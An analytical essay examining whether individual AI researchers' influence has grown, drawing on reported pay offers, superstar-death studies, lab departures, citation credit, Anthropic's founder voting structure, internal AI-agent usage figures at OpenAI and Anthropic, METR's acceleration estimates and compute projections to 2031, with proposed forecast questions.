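| Sum | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million signing bonuses | Altman | Meta and three of its recruits deny it |
| $100 million in total pay for some hires | Bosworth, in WIRED's account | Reported remarks to staff |
| Up to $300 million over four years, offered to at least ten OpenAI employees | WIRED | Press report |
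| $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, from Apple | Bloomberg | Press report |
| Base pay of $245,000 to $685,000 for OpenAI's research scientists | US government filings | Documented |

*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports Bosworth's remarks and Pang's pay package. In *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, Siegler quotes WIRED on the largest offers. Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* gives the base pay.

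None of the nine-figure sums comes from a contract or a company filing. Altman had a reason to make Meta look desperate, and Bosworth had a reason to stop Meta's existing staff from asking for the same money. But according to 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also confirmed that Meta was making huge offers and called them cheap compared with the value at stake. Very large packages almost certainly existed, but the exact amounts are uncertain.

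Altman also said that Meta's campaign had failed. Within days, *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence' effort* (Sternlicht, 2025) judged him at least partly wrong, because some of OpenAI's researchers had left for Meta.

*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's rivals responded by hiring from Meta and from one another. Pay was also high for employees well below the top. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025. The *Wall Street Journal*, cited by Wilkins in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor*, reported that figure and found it was 34 times the average at comparable technology companies in the year before they went public.

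### The market in 2026

The hiring contest continued in 2026, and Anthropic now attracted many of the best-known people. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on protein structure at Google DeepMind, announced his move in June. Google also lost Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) lists these moves and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned colleagues that more and more recruits were coming for the money.

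In China, the annual pay that ordinary researchers expected also doubled in a year, to at least 2 million yuan (very roughly $280,000), according to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. A few people on each company's model team earned more than 100 million yuan.

High pay did not enlarge Meta's research staff. Over one year the company hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to figures cited in an essay by 宁明亮Seerning. Anthropic's median researcher tenure of 0.8 years is doubtful evidence of the high turnover that the essay infers from it, because Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% in the year. If a group grows steadily at that rate and nobody leaves, half its members will have joined in the previous nine months.

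### How pay compares with compute

A package of $300 million over four years averages $75 million a year. That is more than four times the median pay of an S&P company's chief executive in 2024, which was $17.1 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). It is also just under 1% of the $8 billion or so that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025. A researcher would be worth the money if they made that compute 1% more productive than the next-best candidate could.

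Even pay on this scale may be growing more slowly than compute budgets. Someone paid 1% of Anthropic's compute costs in 2023 would have received $4.3 million, and their pay would have had to rise 90-fold by the third quarter of 2026 to remain at 1%.

As a group, staff are still a large expense. OpenAI's stock awards for 2025 were about $6 billion, more than a third of what it spent on compute that year. The comparison is rough because stock awards require no cash when they are granted, and the figure includes employees who do no research.

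Pay varies widely between researchers. Meta's research scientists had a median pay of about $400,000 in 2025, according to Fortune, so $75 million is about 190 times the median. If stock and bonuses tripled the median, the ratio would still be more than 60. In the earlier example of a team that grew from ten people to 1,000, a researcher needed a hundred times the average member's influence to keep a tenth of the total. The ratio of top pay to median pay is roughly in that range. If pay measured influence well, this would be striking evidence against the relative half of Christiano's claim.

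### Why a high price may not mean high output

Scarcity alone can raise pay. A recruiter quoted by 智能涌现 estimates that only about 200 people in China can lead a large pre-training run. People learn to do this by running thousands of chips at once, and few companies have that many. These leaders' pay should fall as more people gain the experience, even if their work stays the same.

Employers may also be paying for secrets. A model's "recipe" includes its size, its mixture of training text and the many small tricks that made it work. Most of the cost of developing a recipe comes from failed experiments, and somebody who saw them fail can save a new employer from repeating them. In late 2024 Zhou Chang, who had led work at Alibaba on models that handle images as well as text, moved to ByteDance for a package worth tens of millions of yuan. 智能涌现 credits him with a quick breakthrough that became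 the basis of ByteDance's video model, Seedance. If that is right, ByteDance gained a great deal, but some of what it gained was knowledge that Alibaba already had.

宁明亮Seerning argues that employers set pay according to how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person. If a researcher adds $20 million to her company's profits and would cost it another $80 million by joining a rival, the company should be willing to pay up to $100 million to keep her, five times what she produces. The essay adds that this premium goes to whichever job is the current bottleneck, so a researcher's market value can drop when the bottleneck moves, even if her ability hasn't changed.

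A famous researcher's name can also attract investors and recruits, which would be worth paying for even if the researcher had no more good ideas. Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean and three other senior Google researchers founded in August 2026, says it received thousands of job applications within 24 hours of its launch.

Each of these explanations makes pay a poor measure of output and undermines any estimate of how large a researcher's effect is. They weaken the absolute half of the claim less than they first appear to, because a person who can take a valuable recipe from one company to another does affect the outcome.

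### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Departures allow a more direct test, since colleagues carry on without the person. But people choose when to leave, and if they tend to leave when a project is failing, their departure will look more harmful than it was.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) avoided this problem by studying sudden deaths. Its initial sample was 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still active in research. Excluding the 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated left 112.

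These scientists had an average of 47 co-authors each on the faculties of American medical schools. The study matched the co-authors with scientists who were at the same career stage, had been publishing at a similar rate, and had worked with a star who did not die. It then compared how output changed in the two groups, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose a co-author's output, weighted for quality, falls from 10 papers to 9 after the death, while the matched scientist's falls from 10 to 9.6. The death then accounts for a loss of 0.6 papers, or 6%.

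The actual loss was 5% to 8%, and it lasted. Co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's lost more. Co-authors whose star had been well connected at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, lost no more than others. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that losing the star's ideas hurt co-authors more than losing the star's connections.

If the 47 co-authors were about equally productive, together they lost the output of two to four of them, in addition to the papers the star would have written. That is a large total effect for one person to have, but a small one for each colleague, who kept more than 90% of their output.

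The effect on the whole field may be smaller still. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* found that after a star's death, collaborators published less but outsiders published more, apparently because the outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star. Some of a leading scientist's influence therefore comes from keeping other ideas out.

These results don't apply directly to AI companies. The co-authors were faculty members, often with their own laboratories, whereas an AI team shares a single training run and may suffer more from losing someone. A researcher who changes employer also continues to produce ideas for a competitor.

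### Departures from OpenAI

OpenAI lost two of its most senior people, Sutskever and Murati, in 2024. The same method can be applied crudely to OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Anthropic as the comparison.

| Company | Mid-2024 model | Best model by June 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 128.8 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 161.7 | 32.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 130.0 | Claude Fable 5: 162.5 | 32.5 |

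OpenAI shows no sign of having slowed relative to Anthropic. But if each score is uncertain by about 2.5 points, as Kimi K3's was, the comparison could miss a five-point difference, or about four months of progress at the recent pace. That is longer than most record-setting models have held the lead since 2024.

There are other reasons for caution. The people who left may have done much of the early work on models released after their departure. OpenAI's spending on compute also more than doubled in 2025, which could have made up for the lost talent. And Anthropic is a poor comparison because it was hiring from OpenAI at the time.

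### New laboratories

Anthropic is the best evidence that a departing group can matter. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Its 2023 model, Claude 2, probably had the third-largest training run up to then, with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023). Anthropic's founders changed who leads the field, but they also hired thousands of people along the way, as Christiano had said successful founders would.

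Later groups have achieved less. Thinking Machines, Murati's company, was still about 11 months behind the frontier when it released its first large model, and it had already lost several founders. Lilian Weng became the fourth to leave within a year when she resigned in late July 2026, citing her health, and two days later news emerged that she was joining OpenAI to lead research on self-improving AI systems, according to 新智元. Researchers evidently also move back to the large companies.

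Discovery Loop will be an unusually good test of how much individual researchers matter because of who founded it. Jeff Dean left Google with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, who had co-led the Gemini models. The company plans to build AI systems that propose, run and learn from experiments, starting with machine learning. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it had 43 staff and had raised $1.2 billion by 2 December 2026. The company has not disclosed its valuation, though Business Insider reported in August that it was discussing one of around $10 billion.

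That is an enormous price for a company that consisted of little more than its founders, but a modest sum for frontier research, since it would have paid for less than two months of OpenAI's research compute in 2025. The four founders left Google but still rely on its parent, Alphabet, for chips. Alphabet invested in the round and has a long-term agreement to supply computing, according to the start-up's law firm, Wilson Sonsini.

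Nobody can yet measure how fast Discovery Loop is progressing. It says it built its own version-control system and a scheduler for its chips within days, which suggests a capable team but can't be compared with a model's score. Four months is also too short to tell whether Google has slowed, because any large model it released in that time was mostly designed before the founders left.

Even after several years, a handful of cases will prove little. If one in four laboratories founded by famous researchers reached the frontier, compared with one in eight founded by other people, four laboratories of each kind would produce an average of 1 and 0.5 successes, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Famous founders also raise far more money, so their successes would partly reflect the compute they could buy. A convincing study would need dozens of departures, each matched with a comparable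 team that lost nobody.

### Credit for ideas

Citations should show whose ideas other researchers use. Cottier and colleagues compared companies' citations using more than 66,000 publications from 2010 to 2023. DeepMind's authors averaged 47 citations each per year, and Microsoft's averaged 26. Cottier and colleagues also listed important innovations and checked how often the ten largest documented language models used them. Google's innovations appeared most often, about three times as often as OpenAI's.

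The study measured credit by company, but very few people wrote the papers behind some of the innovations. Shazeer alone wrote the paper that introduced SwiGLU, a formula inside each layer of many language models. The paper on layer normalisation had three authors, the paper on sparse attention had four, and the paper on the Transformer had eight. The paper that corrected the balance between model size and training text had 22, including Vinyals. A few people therefore greatly influenced the models of 2023, though all these papers appeared before Christiano made his forecast.

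Evidence on later changes is weaker. In July 2025, Guo and colleagues collected citation counts that allow a comparison of Meta's three main Llama reports.

| Report | Authors | Citations per month | Citations per month per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, February 2023 | 14 | 598 | 43 |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 68 | 668 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3, July 2024 | 559 | 451 | 0.8 |

The reports attracted broadly similar attention, but each author's equal share of it fell about fiftyfold. That fall could reflect shrinking relative influence or a more generous policy on authorship, and the figures aren't enough to tell which.

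Dividing credit equally among authors doesn't work for the largest papers. One correction to the h-index divides the square of a researcher's h by the total number of authors on the papers that count towards h. A researcher whose only paper is the first Gemini report, which has 1,361 authors, scores less than 0.001, while one whose only paper was written alone and cited once scores 1.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for citation counts than authorship is. Companies now keep many of their best methods secret, so the people who invent them receive no citations for them. Discovery Loop describes three of its founders as among the most-cited researchers in AI, and credits its team with work on distillation, word2vec and step-by-step reasoning. That reputation comes from a time when Google published much of its research. Researchers who have spent the past four years inside a closed laboratory might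 have done equally impressive work that outsiders would never see.

### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Formal control is easier to measure, because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose it. Anthropic plans to issue a single Class F share to a company that its seven co-founders own. The share carries no right to profits but has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders.

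Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the special share's 50.1% of the votes on ordinary issues, according to Mint. Four founders who agree can therefore win every simple-majority vote in which the share counts, even if the holders of the other 49.9% all oppose them. Dividing the 50.1% equally would give each founder about 7%, which understates their power. A founder can also sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the listing without losing a say in the special share.

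Other employees will receive a class of stock that votes only on limited matters, so a new researcher has almost no formal control, however large the company's budget becomes. The seven founders keep 50.1% of the vote however many people Anthropic employs. The company has $900.9 billion of long-term commitments, mostly for computing.

The founders' control is limited because a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic will elect a majority of the board, and the Class F share has no vote on those seats. Shareholders also rarely vote on which model to train. The founders' influence over research depends more on their jobs. Dario Amodei runs the company, and his sister Daniela, a founder who is not a researcher, is its president and chairs the board.

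### Judging both halves

Individual researchers probably have more influence in absolute terms than they used to, if influence is measured in money. Top researchers receive pay packages and investments far larger than most companies could once have justified. Ordinary researchers work with more compute, judging by Anthropic, whose compute costs per employee nearly doubled in the year to September 2026. Scarcity and secrecy explain part of the pay, though, and OpenAI's record after 2024 suggests that a rich company can lose even very senior people without an obvious setback. It is unknown whether one researcher now adds more to the percentage rate of progress than in 2022.

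The relative half of Christiano's claim is right for the average researcher, almost by arithmetic. Anthropic's headcount has grown more than sixtyfold since early 2023, so an equal share of the influence is less than a sixtieth of what it was. The claim is unproven for the few people who decide on training runs, because their groups may hardly have grown. It looks wrong for founders who lock in their votes, although Christiano said in the same discussion that founders would keep a lot of influence as their companies grew. He wrote "individual researchers", which most naturally means ordinary researchers, and on that reading both halves have held up.

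### Pay and votes in 2031

If Anthropic lists its shares, it will normally have to publish its median employee's total pay every year. That makes it possible to test both halves together: *Between the first year for which Anthropic publishes its median pay and 2030, will that pay rise after inflation, while falling by an average of at least a fifth a year as a share of the company's compute costs?*

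The first figure will probably cover 2027 or 2028, because newly listed companies get extra time. The figure for 2030 should appear in the spring of 2031. The answer will be yes only if compute costs grow about 25% a year faster than pay. The median employee may well work in sales, and pay is only a rough guide to influence, but the numbers for compute costs and pay should both come from the company's own reports. If American regulators abolish the disclosure before then, the forecaster should cancel the question.

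A separate forecast question should cover the founders' voting control: *On 1 December 2031, will Anthropic's co-founders still control more than half of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters?* The answer should come from the company's latest annual statement to shareholders. Only people who were among the seven founders in 2026 should count, so that the answer isn't yes merely because a successor has inherited the special share.

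## What AI agents change, from the laboratories' own records

Headcounts, author lists and pay leave out the work done by AI agents. By August 2026, coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for about three hours for every hour that the staff worked. Habryka's revised hope for small teams depended on tools like these, because ten people with plenty of compute may not need 500 colleagues if agents can do most of the research. But the large developers have the same agents, often before anyone else, and may gain more from them than a small team would.

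Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell coding agents and benefit when those agents look productive.

### A researcher's day at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) gives the most detailed figures. In mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so each human workday came with 24.8 hours of agent time (eWeek, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*). Several agents can run at once, and the count includes agents that other agents start. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than staff worked.

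Running time is a measure of effort. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the count.

The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to $150,000 and $1.75 million. At those prices, the median researcher's agents cost less than a research scientist's base pay, and the heaviest tenth of users each used computing worth more than twice the highest base salary. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including some people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

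OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

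OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Code was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring of training runs have grown notably since then, while high-level planning has remained a very small share.

That fraction could understate the agents' part in planning, because decisions take few words. Suppose an agent uses 200 tokens to recommend one of two experiments and 20,000 to write the code for it. The recommendation is about 1% of the output, even if it decides which experiment is run. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so the fraction is probably low partly because people still do much of the planning.

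### Spending that doubles every month

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' agent use had recently been doubling roughly every month. Its method allows the growth rate to change at certain dates, so the estimate describes only the most recent period.

That stretch may have been unusual. Willison (2026) reproduces OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's daily use, which rose from about $50 in April to $150 in June, levelled off, and then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. He guesses the last jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the monthly doubling partly reflects a single switch to a better model. A more expensive model would also raise the dollar figure without any increase in work.

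But Anthropic's internal use of Claude grew about as fast over a longer period. Rai reports from the amended filing that the value of this use at list prices rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, about doubling each month. In April, that value overtook what Anthropic pays its staff, excluding stock.

Use can't keep doubling every month for long. Within a year, $600 a day would become about $2.5 million a day. Suppose OpenAI has 1,000 people in research (an invented figure) who use an average of $940 of compute a day, the lowest average that fits the published median and 90th percentile. At this rate of growth, their use would match OpenAI's planned compute budget for 2026 in a little over seven months, or in ten months if the compute costs OpenAI a seventh of the list price. Well before then, agents would compete with experiments and customers for chips.

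### What Anthropic counts

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic counts the lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. People typed only part of the remaining code, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and other automatic tools produced some of the rest.

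Anthropic's share-sale filing puts Claude's share of the company's code at more than 90% for September. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing counts "contributions" without defining them, and doesn't explain how much of Claude's code people had to correct. The two figures may therefore measure different things. Anthropic also warns that nobody outside the company has verified several of its operating figures.

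The amount of code has grown much faster than Claude's share of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. For the third quarter, the filing reports more than 45 times the 2024 average. If the figures are comparable, the code merged per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter.

Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", which covers more than code. The share was 26% in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work belonged in that category.

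A share like this can rise without people doing any less. Suppose people lead 99 of the 100 tasks a laboratory completes each month. Later, people still lead 99, and Claude leads 35 that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Claude's share is then 26%.

Some of Claude's work seems additional in this sense. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so presumably nobody would have done the work. The fixes helped customers but probably did little to make the next model more capable. In a July note, METR (2026) warned that reports of AI's contributions to research favour successes and are therefore hard to generalise from.

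### Why more code is not more research

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. The company has also found that code review has become a bottleneck. If agents write ten times as much code and people can check only twice as much, the rest has to wait or go in unchecked. OpenAI likewise doubts that research will speed up in proportion to its measures of agent use, since the tasks hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' time.

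METR's Thomas Kwa drew a stronger conclusion from the same figure. Kwa (2026) assumed that each new line is as good and as concise as the old ones, and found that eight times the code implied, under every standard economic model he tried, that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

A simple model shows how much the assumption matters. It treats research output as the square root of code multiplied by everything else a researcher does. If everything else stays the same, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output, and 45 times the code gives 6.7 times the output. But if agents write four lines where a person would have written one, 45 times the code is equivalent to about 11 times, and output rises 3.4 times.

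In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that AI let them produce four times as much. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considers a literal fourfold gain very unlikely. It would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour.

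The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of Anthropic's best internal model put the gain at about twelvefold on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. Those answers came from interviews and informal polls on Slack. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

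### How much faster the models improve

The best available measure of research progress is the improvement in the models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast Anthropic's models improved since October 2025 with how fast they improved in the 19 months before that. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

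Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

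Anthropic had been more cautious, saying in an August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the speed-up had passed two. In September, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on tests of the model, that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5-fold.

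The card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave a speed-up of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR got a higher figure because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 over these reports is therefore partly due to better data, and doesn't show that research sped up by that much in a few weeks.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. Chan and Huamani report that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. The index also covers mostly tasks that are easy to check, where AI systems tend to improve fastest. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

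Anthropic's figures shrink as they get closer to the finished model.

| What grew at Anthropic | Increase | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of internal Claude use, January to September 2026 | more than 250-fold | Anthropic, at list prices |
| Code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 against 2024 | more than 45-fold | Anthropic |
| Staff output with AI against without it, October 2026 | about 12-fold | Staff, in informal polls |
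| Pace of model improvement, against March 2024 to October 2025 | about 1.9-fold | METR |

The rows cover different periods, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gaps between them are too large for that to be the main explanation. Using the growth in code to measure progress would give a figure that is wrong by a factor of more than 20.

### If agents replace staff, or if compute is scarce

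In the earlier example, 1,000 people at a laboratory share $10 billion of compute equally. If agents take over most of the work and the laboratory keeps 100 people, each of them directs $100 million instead of $10 million and has 1% of the influence instead of 0.1%. The smaller team and each remaining person's greater relative influence would both contradict Christiano's forecast.

Now suppose that agents can do everything the researchers do, but the laboratory has enough chips for only 1,000 large experiments a year. More agents would mean more proposals for the same 1,000 slots. The agents might choose better experiments, but they would also use some of the chips. A competitor with equally good agents and a tenth of the compute could run only 100, and hiring or firing people would make little difference to either company. Which case is closer to the truth depends largely on the elasticity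 of substitution between labour and compute.

Continued hiring is evidence against the view that AI agents simply replace staff. Anthropic's technical staff grew about 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026, as Claude took over most of the company's coding. Anthropic suggests that a 100-person company can increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one, but it has kept growing itself. Its hiring also somewhat weakens the argument that compute limits progress, because extra researchers would add little if experiments were the only limit. The company may have hired simply because it had the money, or because people who can direct agents have become more valuable.

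There are signs that agents are replacing people in particular jobs. Anthropic now hires fewer junior engineers. At OpenAI, researchers post less in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. Agents seem to be taking over work that colleagues used to do for one another.

AI agents are less reliable at choosing what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, and had its models suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the suggestion from Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. A laboratory that replaced its best researchers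 with these models would probably make worse decisions.

The best evidence that compute is scarce comes from a week in August when OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. The chips devoted to experiments with models of that class fell by 59%, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models. Based on OpenAI's percentages, total chip use in these experiments fell by only about 2%. Evidently the researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

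By contrast, METR found that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which suggests that better or more plentiful labour can help even when training runs follow their old trend. But the finding doesn't cover compute for experiments, and Anthropic's compute for research and internal use grew almost fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026. METR also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

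OpenAI's 90th-percentile researcher uses almost 12 times as much agent time, measured in dollars, as the median researcher. If ten people in a group of 100 used $7,000 of agent time a day and the rest used $600, those ten would account for 56% of the total. If the heavy users are simply early adopters, the others will catch up and the gap will shrink. If they are much better at directing agents, a few people could end up steering most of the research, and the average researcher's share of influence would be an even poorer guide to the influence of those few. Heavy use could also come from the type of work, since some experiments need many agents whoever runs them.

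OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the heaviest 1% of users within the company were running more than 60 agent-hours a day by June. Nobody outside the company knows whether those users also produced the best results.

### What a team of ten could buy

A small team can afford many agents. If ten people each used $7,000 worth of agents a day, as OpenAI's heavy users do, the team would spend $17.5 million in a year of 250 working days. Several new AI companies have raised far more than that. OpenAI's research compute in 2025 cost about 450 times the team's annual spending.

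Agents can make very small software teams highly effective. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes how OpenClaw began as a personal experiment and became the most popular project on GitHub, the code-sharing site, by user votes. Its creator, Steinberger, used about 100 agents, each costing roughly $13,000 a month, or $3,000 in a more economical set-up. Habryka had this kind of success in mind when he compared small software teams with large ones. But a program like OpenClaw can use a model somebody else trained, while a team trying to build a frontier model has to pay for its own experiments and training run.

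Large developers also pay less for their agents. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly $7 for each dollar it spent on computing for paying customers. At that ratio, agent use with a list price of $7,000 costs Anthropic about $1,000. A small team can avoid much of the markup by running an open-weight model on rented chips, but it then has to use a less capable model.

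Habryka's scenario required exclusive access to a better coding model, which the large developers now have. The productivity gains that METR described came from models Anthropic had not released, the latest of which finished training in September or October. Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access and large budgets for running agents could reinforce each other. If better agents help build the next model, the company that has them first also gets the next ones first.

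In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers worked on it for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of compute, which a small team could easily afford. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models, a limit that a company can only discover if it has such models to test on.

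No small team has yet used cheap agents to build a frontier model. Discovery Loop, which plans to automate research from the start, is the best current test, but it is too new to judge. For now, agents have made research labour cheap for everyone. This helps small teams with tasks that need little compute, and makes the shortage of compute matter more for everything else.

### What counts as a team

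Agents also make it harder to say how large a team is. Ten researchers who use agents at OpenAI's average rate have 31 agent-workdays for every 10 of their own. They would be a team of 41 if an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a colleague's, or 13 if it were worth a tenth as much. Nobody has measured the relative value of agent time, and it surely differs between fixing a bug and choosing an experiment.

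It makes sense to keep counting only people when assessing Christiano's claim. He was arguing about how many people it takes to compete, and agents would count as compute in that argument, since a company has to pay for the chips they run on. Counting agents as team members would make the claim true almost automatically, because their running time is growing much faster than headcount.

That choice also means the claim could be proved wrong. If OpenAI halved its research staff and ran ten times as many agents, its team would count as smaller.

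### People per dollar of compute in 2031

Each researcher's reach grows as the number of human researchers per unit of research compute falls, and Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of that fall. In September 2025, the company had about 1,200 technical employees and was spending about $4.2 billion a year on compute for research and internal use, or roughly 280 people per billion dollars. A year later, it had about 3,000 technical employees and was spending about $26 billion, or 115 people per billion. Both estimates assume that Anthropic divided its compute among uses in the third quarter as it had in the first half of the year. Some of the fall is due to the expensive short contracts it signed in 2026.

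A suitable question is: *For 2030, will Anthropic have fewer than 20 technical employees for each billion dollars of compute spent on research and internal use, in 2026 dollars?*

For the answer to be yes, the ratio would have to fall by about a third every year. If compute grew tenfold and technical staff fivefold, the ratio would still be about 57, and the answer would be no. If the ratio kept falling as fast as it did in the year to September 2026, it would drop below 3.

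The compute figure should be the total compute and infrastructure costs in Anthropic's annual report, minus the cost of serving customers. The number of technical employees should be the year-end headcount multiplied by the most recent share of technical staff that Anthropic publishes in 2030 or 2031. If it publishes neither that share nor a count of its technical staff, the forecaster should cancel the question.

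A low ratio could result from agents replacing people or from the company buying chips faster than it hires. The forecaster should therefore also record the number of technical employees. If that number is below 3,000 while Anthropic is still at the frontier, agents have probably replaced staff. If it is several times higher, compute has simply grown faster than the team.

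## What forecasters expect to 2031, and what could bend the trends

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute. A developer that started there and tripled its budget every year would be spending $9.7 trillion a year by 2031. If it quadrupled its budget instead, as Anthropic has been doing, it would be spending $41 trillion, about a third of the $118 trillion the world produced in 2025, according to World Bank figures reported by Mint.

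No company will spend that much on computing, so growth has to slow sharply within five years. The timing is the hardest part to forecast, because small differences lead to very different budgets. If spending triples for one more year and then grows by 30% a year, it reaches about $340 billion in 2031. With a second year of tripling before the slowdown, it reaches about $790 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $105 billion a year by August 2026. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) calculate that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. They call this extrapolation very naive and use it only to show that either growth slows in that time or AI transforms the economy.

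But the slowdown that seems inevitable hadn't clearly started by then. The two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, a faster annual pace than in 2025.

### Projections and plans

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019 and found that the hardware cost of the leading system had roughly doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost about $7 billion. They projected that if growth continued at the same rate, the leading system in 2030 would cost about $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts of power.

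That is the purchase price of one cluster, which a company would use for several years. Epoch AI's estimates imply a cost of $8.5 billion per gigawatt-year, so renting 9 gigawatts would cost about $77 billion a year.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used, would probably be physically feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chip supply as the tightest limits. Whether anyone would pay for such a run was a separate question. In newer work, Epoch AI is more cautious about how long growth can last. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of power capacity in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025 to 2027, down from threefold a year before 2025.

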